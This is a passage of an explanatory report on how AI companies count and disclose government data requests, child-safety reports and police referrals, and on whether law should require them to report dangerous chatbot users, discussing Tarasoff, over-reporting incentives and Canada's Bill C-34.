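One request can cover several accounts. OpenAI's 146 non-content disclosures in late 2025 covered 307 accounts, about two per request. The 20 non-content requests to Anthropic covered 55 accounts. However, Anthropic appears to count every account that a request covered, even if it provided no data, while OpenAI counts accounts whose data it disclosed.

One person can also appear several times. If police obtained Heron's name with a subpoena and her chats with a warrant, OpenAI would count two requests and might count her account under both. If she had a second account, it would raise the number again. But several people at the clinic might share one account. OpenAI's figures for late 2025 add up to 392 accounts, but they don't show how many people were involved.

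Before sending the subpoena, police might have asked OpenAI to preserve Heron's chats. Anthropic counts preservation requests separately and received seven, covering 29 accounts, in late 2025. OpenAI's report has no separate category for them.

### National security requests

The figures above exclude demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the US government can use to obtain content and non-content data. They also exclude national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval to get basic information about a user's identity. US law bars companies from publishing exact numbers for either. The government argues that exact figures could help its targets work out which services it watches. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court let it stop Twitter from publishing them.

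Companies report national security demands in numerical bands. They can use narrower bands if they combine all types of demand, and narrower ones still if they publish annually after a year's delay. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic chose the delayed format and reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for 2024. Either company might have received dozens of demands or none.

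Microsoft reports each type of demand separately, so it must give the numbers in bands of 500. In the first half of 2025 it received at most 499 FISA orders for content, which affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, or an average of at least 67 per order. A small number of demands can therefore expose many users. Microsoft notes that fewer people than accounts were probably affected, because one person may use several of its services.

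### Companies with many other products

Microsoft reports no separate figure for its Copilot chatbot. A request for someone's Copilot history could be among the 27,412 requests, along with those for Outlook emails and Xbox records. Microsoft also received 190 requests about business customers' accounts and had to disclose content in 45 of them, but it does not say whether any involved Copilot.

Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram and a chatbot called Meta AI, received 374,516 government requests in the first half of 2025, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Meta supplied data in response to 78.7% of them. About 46,000 were emergency disclosures. Voronoi gives no separate number for the chatbot. If even one request in 500 involved Meta AI, that would be nearly 750 requests, close to OpenAI's total for all its services a year later.

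Google has traditionally counted requests by country and type of legal process, so its reports do not show how often police ask for Gemini chats. xAI does not appear to publish comparable figures for Grok. Usable numbers on chatbot data therefore come only from companies whose main business is AI, and even OpenAI does not report ChatGPT and API requests separately.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

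AI companies send far more user information to the authorities through child-safety reports than in response to government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for these reports, or about 159 for every government request it received. These reports should be counted separately because US law requires companies to file them without being asked.

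*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* says that OpenAI filed 947 reports, covering 3,252 pieces of content, in the first half of 2024. In the same period a year later, OpenAI filed 75,027 reports, covering 74,559 pieces. The number of reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold, so part of the increase in reports probably came from a change in how OpenAI divided material between them. More users, more image uploads and better detection could all have contributed to the rest, so the figures do not show how much abuse itself increased.

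These figures also don't equal the number of offenders. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports in the worst cases. One image can also appear in several accounts.

Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 and published how it found the material. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, and a classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. The other 254 are unexplained. The breakdown is still useful because a classifier's judgement about a new image is much more likely to be wrong than a match with a known one. For the previous half-year, Anthropic published only the number of pieces of content (5,005), so readers cannot tell how fast its reports are increasing.

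### Has OpenAI kept its promise about referrals?

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O’Leary promised the Canadian government "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". In her February 2026 letter, she set no deadline and did not specify what OpenAI would publish.

On 30 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September, over seven times the number of emergency requests it had received from police in the previous six months. If those periods are typical, police learn about dangerous ChatGPT users mainly from OpenAI's own referrals, and the company's regular transparency figures leave out most of these contacts.

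A single rounded number only technically fulfils the promise. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Canadians still don't know how many went to Canadian police. OpenAI may have given the Canadian government more detail in private, but that would not help the public judge the company's looser criteria for referrals.

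OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will be a better test of what the company discloses. It will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". A new edition will follow every six months. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

OpenAI is also introducing measures that it could count. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. If OpenAI published only the number of referrals, readers could not tell whether a drop meant fewer dangerous users or more paused accounts.

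Anthropic's report about the Lee County woman led to her arrest, but the company publishes no count of such referrals on its Transparency Hub. Microsoft says it occasionally reports users who seem about to harm themselves or others, but its web page doesn't give a number either.

### Other gaps

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many referrals police found to be groundless. The nearest figure is Anthropic's count of overturned bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. That is 0.4% of bans, but it is not an error rate because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic also does not break down the bans by reason, so the total may include both suspected spies and people who used Claude from an unsupported country.

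Reverse prompt warrants have no category of their own, so OpenAI presumably counts the Maine warrant as a single content request. A separate count would be useful. The public would have had little idea how quickly police were adopting geofence warrants if Google had not published its numbers in 2021. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020.

OpenAI and Anthropic also don't report how often a gag order prevents them from notifying users. Microsoft received 1,823 such orders in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of its US legal demands. If the proportion at OpenAI were similar, about a third of its US demands would bar it from telling the user.

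OpenAI's half-yearly reports also leave out civil subpoenas, which the company handles separately from government requests. In late 2025, it disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to government requests for content, while a judge in the New York Times case ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations. Microsoft includes a summary of civil requests in the downloadable version of its report.

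OpenAI publishes a separate report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report 2025* covers the calendar year, so its figures cannot be matched directly with the half-yearly ones. The Act requires companies to break down orders from national authorities by country and to publish median response times. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, says its median time for a substantive response is much longer than for an initial reply because it checks the legal requirements and often has to ask the government questions. Response times could therefore help show whether a company examines requests before answering them.

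Finally, companies do not count the public attributions they have corrected or withdrawn. If Anthropic found that it had blamed the wrong group in a threat report, it could edit that page, but readers would still not know how often such mistakes occur.

### What a fuller report could contain

| Subject | What the company would count | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | Flags, cases that staff reviewed and referrals, by country and type of threat | How many flagged users the company reports |
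| Outcomes | Cases closed without action, police visits, arrests, charges, convictions and unknown results | How often police find a real danger |
| Mistakes | Wrong user, misread text, and corrections sent to police | Which errors are most common |
| Government requests | Rejected, narrowed or no data found; content or only non-content disclosed | Whether the company resists weak demands |
| Reverse prompt warrants | Warrants received and accounts identified | Whether police are searching for unknown users |
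| Notice | Users told before disclosure, told later or never told | How many people could challenge a demand |
| Civil demands | Subpoenas and court orders, and accounts or conversations disclosed | How much data leaves through lawsuits |
| Public attributions | Published, disputed, corrected and withdrawn | How often the company admits an error |

The outcomes of referrals would be the hardest data to collect, because police may never tell the company how a case ended. A high number of unknown outcomes would still show that the company cannot check its own accuracy. Known outcomes would need careful definitions, since a police visit without further action does not prove that the referral was a mistake.

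Detailed figures could also identify people. If OpenAI reported one referral in a small country, a local journalist might work out who it was about. The company could avoid this by combining the figures for small countries or publishing them a year late, while still giving exact worldwide totals.

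## Should AI companies be required to report dangerous users?

In the United States and Canada, an AI company that believes a user is about to kill someone can usually tell the police, but no general law requires it to. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, politicians and legal scholars have proposed requiring such reports. The main Canadian proposal, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would instead create official guidelines on when companies should contact the police and make companies disclose how often they do.

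### The case for a duty

An AI company may be the only one that knows about a user's plan to hurt someone. The woman in the Palm Beach County case, for example, did not know that her former boyfriend was telling ChatGPT he would kill her.

Without a legal duty to report, a private company decides whether anyone else learns about a dangerous user. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, told CFJC Today that self-regulation isn't working and that such wealthy companies should not decide what is safe for vulnerable people. Each company also sets its own policy, as the law professor Emily Laidlaw points out in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). A threat typed to ChatGPT might be reported to police, while the same threat typed to a smaller company's chatbot might not. A legal duty would set a common minimum. It would also give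 employees a rule to cite when they disagree with their managers, as some did at OpenAI in June 2025.

Other professions and industries already have reporting duties. Diab notes that Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act may already require AI companies to report suspected threats to life.

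The effect of a reporting duty depends on how often companies would report users without one. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the two Florida users though no law required it. A duty would matter more for companies that rarely report anyone, and for borderline users such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Laidlaw told 620 CKRM, a Canadian radio station, that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. She wants companies to act on serious safety concerns even when a threat isn't imminent, but considers it unworkable to report every suspicion. A rule that covers those serious concerns without also covering every suspicion would be hard to write.

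### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

The best-known American precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her family sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist with good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. According to Lior, most US states now recognise some version of this duty.

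The therapist in the Tarasoff case had already told the police about his patient's threat. A law that required only a police report would not have made him do anything more, and Tarasoff would still not have been warned. The court also held that the campus police had no duty to warn her, even though they knew about the threat, because they had no special relationship with her or the patient.

An AI company has a much weaker relationship with its users than a therapist has with patients. Suppose Heron, the invented clinic worker, tells someone that she wants to kill her manager. A therapist could ask whether she has a weapon, see her again the next day or try to have her admitted to hospital. OpenAI's reviewers can close her account or call the police, but they have never met her and have not agreed to treat her. A court might see the relationship differently if a company marketed its chatbot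 as a source of emotional support.

Training matters because *Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standards of their profession, so a therapist can breach the duty by overlooking a danger that a competent colleague would have recognised. Content reviewers have no comparable professional standard, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a company is liable only when its staff conclude that a user is dangerous, or also when they should have. Under the narrower rule, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because its leaders did not think she posed a credible and imminent risk. Under the broader rule, a jury would judge their decision in hindsight, when the warning signs look much clearer.

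Lior thinks a duty to report is easier to justify for AI companies because their confidentiality obligations are weak. A therapist who warns someone breaks a strict professional obligation, while an American AI company has few such obligations. But *Tarasoff* made an exception to a strong protection that encourages patients to speak openly, and Heron would be subject to the exception without having that protection.

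Scale is the biggest problem for the analogy with therapists. A therapist sees dozens of patients and can think carefully about each one, but a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users. Many of them write violent things without naming a target, so the company has nobody to warn. In 1985, California's legislature narrowed even the therapist's duty to serious threats that a patient has communicated against a reasonably identifiable victim.

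*Tarasoff* therefore gives some support to a duty to report in cases like the one in Palm Beach County, where reviewers read a specific threat against a particular woman. It is a poor basis for requiring companies to predict which users will become violent.

### Why a duty could produce too many reports

If the law punishes companies for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless person, they have a strong incentive to report too many people. Suppose a company loses L when it fails to report someone who then commits an attack, and C when it reports someone harmless. If p is the probability that a user will attack, reporting is cheaper for the company when

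pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a missed attack cost the company $10 million and a mistaken report cost it $1,000 (both figures are invented), it would save money by reporting anyone with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking. If each mistaken report cost it $100,000, the threshold would rise to about 1%.

Banks face a similar incentive. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that high fines for failing to report money laundering can lead banks to report so many transactions that investigators can no longer tell which ones matter. In that case, lower fines could give investigators better information.

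Police would have to sort the extra reports, and Diab points out that they already struggle with cybercrime and large volumes of digital evidence. In the invented example of a billion users, if fear of liability led reviewers to clear 90% of the false flags instead of 99%, the company would refer ten times as many innocent people but no additional attackers.

Some reported users would get a visit from armed officers. Van Dort, who supports a duty to report, acknowledges that an unexpected visit can frighten people and escalate into serious harm. She thinks expert screening would reduce this risk but could not remove it.

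### Would people stop confiding in chatbots?

Diab expects people to stop discussing difficult emotions with chatbots if they believe a remark could lead to a police visit. He offers no data, but studies of related situations give his concern some support.

In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had volunteers answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some volunteers that software controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who thought they were talking to software reported less fear of revealing personal information and showed their sadness more strongly. Chatbot users might become more guarded if they learned that staff could read their chats, although the volunteers in this experiment did not risk being reported to the police.

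Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of US government monitoring of the internet. Visits fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on the measure. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so the drop suggests that surveillance deterred many harmless people. But page views do not show who stayed away or whether they looked for the information elsewhere.

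*Doing Their Duty* (2014), a study of *Tarasoff* by the economist Griffin Edwards, is the closest to the policy question. It compared homicide rates in US states that adopted different duty-to-warn rules at different times. Edwards estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because therapists avoided potentially violent patients or those patients avoided treatment. This effect is surprisingly large, since probably only a small share of killers had been in therapy, and other differences between the states could explain part of it. The study is still a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

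None of these three studies tested a chatbot whose operator might call the police. Researchers could do so by randomly showing volunteers different notices about police reports and comparing what they then tell the chatbot. One notice should describe voluntary referrals, because companies already make them. If users were equally guarded after that notice and one describing mandatory reports, a legal duty to report would discourage them from confiding little more than current practice does.

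Lawmakers could limit police reports to threats against others and have companies direct suicidal users to a crisis service instead. Users might still hide suicidal thoughts if they didn't know about that distinction or didn't trust it.

### Would companies monitor less?

If companies have to report only the dangerous users they know about, they have a reason to avoid finding out who is dangerous. Lior warns that companies might reduce their monitoring to avoid liability. They could delete chats sooner, encrypt them so that employees could not read them, or have staff read fewer flagged chats. Encryption and quick deletion also protect users' privacy, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had adopted them to escape the duty to report.

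Lawmakers could require companies to scan every chat, but that would be much more intrusive. In the United States, it could also make the companies agents of the government and lead courts to exclude the evidence they found.

A reporting requirement may do little to discourage companies from monitoring chats, since they already do so to protect their own systems and reputations, and many would probably continue. Lawmakers could also protect a company from liability if its staff reviewed a flag promptly and recorded honest reasons for their decision, even if the decision turned out to be wrong. Monitoring would then carry less legal risk, and companies would feel less pressure to report everyone.

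### Proposals that stop short of a broad duty

The proposals differ mainly in who decides that a threat is serious enough for the police.

| Proposal | When it applies | Who decides whether the police are told |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow duty, which Lior supports | Software flags a chat and people at the company review it | The company, under a legal standard |
| A tipline, which Van Dort supports | The company's software flags a serious threat | Outside experts |
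| Guidelines and published numbers, as in Bill C-34 | The company finds content that suggests a risk of serious violence | The company, with official guidance |
| Voluntary standards, which Diab supports | As agreed between the company and the government | The company |

Van Dort models her tipline on the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. The comparison is weakest at the first step, because matching a known image is far more reliable than predicting violence from text. In the example of a billion users, a tipline that received every flag would get about 100,000 reports. If the company's staff reviewed the flags first, the experts would get only about 1,100 reports but would miss any attackers the staff had wrongly cleared.

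Diab describes a similar compromise, suggested by other commentators, in which an independent commission of threat-assessment professionals would stand between companies and the police. Canada already has such an intermediary for money laundering. Banks report suspicious transactions to a federal agency, FINTRAC, which decides what to pass on to investigators. Diab accepts that a commission could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable. But he rejects it as a solution because companies would still scan millions of private conversations and the commission would still work from fragments of text.

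His objection about scanning is weaker for companies that already scan chats, since a commission would not make them scan more. A commission could also obtain context that companies lack. In Tumbler Ridge, a commission with access to both the police files and the chats might have recognised a danger that neither the police nor OpenAI saw in full. However, that access would seriously intrude on privacy, because a government body would combine people's private chats with police and perhaps health records.

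Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each large AI company, with help from police and health professionals. He cites the assurances that Sam Altman gave Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in March 2026. OpenAI agreed to reconsider past cases under its new rules to see whether it should report any, and Solomon planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's approach. Governments can adopt such agreements quickly and change them as evidence improves. But a company can also abandon them, and the companies that most need rules may be the least willing to sign.

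### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It covers large social media services and chatbots, and would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. A chatbot falls under the bill only if it is publicly available and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Regulations would set the minimum number of users a service needs to be covered, though the government could designate smaller services that pose a significant risk.

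The bill does not require companies to report violent users to the police. Instead, Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information it should provide. The guidelines must address content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The danger need not be imminent, so the guidelines could cover users whom OpenAI's 2025 policy left out.

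This wording could conflict with existing privacy law. PIPEDA's rule on crimes requires "reasonable grounds to believe", which is a higher standard in Canadian law than suspicion. A company that followed the guidelines could therefore disclose more than PIPEDA clearly allows, unless Parliament aligned the two.

Under the crisis protocol in Section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a suitable crisis service where they can talk to a person at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the protocol as almost certainly a direct response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

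Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a "crisis service" might include the RCMP. Even if it did, section 51 requires the company to direct the user to the service, not to send it the user's chat. This protects privacy, but the user could ignore the suggestion, so the protocol may do little about someone determined to attack. It could also miss a user who presents a plan as fiction and never states an intention.

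The bill says companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content. In practice, though, section 51 would require automated detection, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses violent intentions unless software recognises what the user has written. Regulations under section 52 could add other measures for the same situations. The government might try to use those regulations to introduce a reporting duty, but a court could object to creating such an important obligation without a clear vote in Parliament.

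Section 58 would make the companies more open about referrals. Each company would have to send the Commission a digital safety plan that includes its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", the number of notifications, the agencies it contacted and the circumstances. It would also have to publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians would normally learn how many reports a company made and which agencies received them. OpenAI did not name the agencies when it announced more than 200 referrals. Canadians would not learn how many reports proved groundless, because the section does not require companies to report outcomes.

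According to DLA Piper, companies that break the law's binding rules could face administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Ignoring a guideline does not appear to be a violation in itself, but after an attack, victims' lawyers could cite the guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Companies might therefore treat the guideline as a duty, which would bring back some of the incentive to over-report.

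On 5 December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the committee will consider amendments in the new year and that the government has the majority to decide which pass. The minister, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes. The debate has centred on banning under-16s from social media and on the definition of hate, so a duty to report to the police may get little attention.

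The bill's rules would not take effect as soon as it passed. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Conservative member of Parliament, citing government estimates, said the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. DLA Piper thinks some provisions could take years to come into force. Until then, Canadian users depend on the companies' own thresholds.

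### British Columbia and the US states

British Columbia Attorney General Niki Sharma said the federal online safety bill lacked a requirement for AI companies to report violent content to police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) called for a reporting threshold for credible threats and plans for harm, but still urged Parliament to pass the bill as quickly as possible.

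Sharma later asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, after Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker. L'Écho de Laval's *Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that she wanted a clearer way to hold people and companies responsible for what AI does. Under such a change, a company could be punished for its chatbot's advice about a shotgun, but not necessarily for failing to report the user who asked. When she discussed the request on 25 September, the federal government had not replied.

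American states have passed many chatbot laws, but most address risks other than dangerous users. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By late August, their table listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including a few from before 2026. Common subjects include telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting children and responding to self-harm. The tracker has a code for emergency reports to the police, but none of the bills in the table carried it. A short code can miss a clause in a long bill, so a state could still require such reports.

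A state can require AI companies to report statistics without requiring them to report users to the police. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how many times they directed users to a crisis service.

Courts could also create a duty to report. Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits claim that OpenAI should have notified the police when it banned the attacker, and *Tarasoff* also began as a negligence claim by a victim's family. If a court accepted the argument, AI companies could be required to report dangerous users before any legislature had defined a threshold for reporting or protected those who make honest mistakes.
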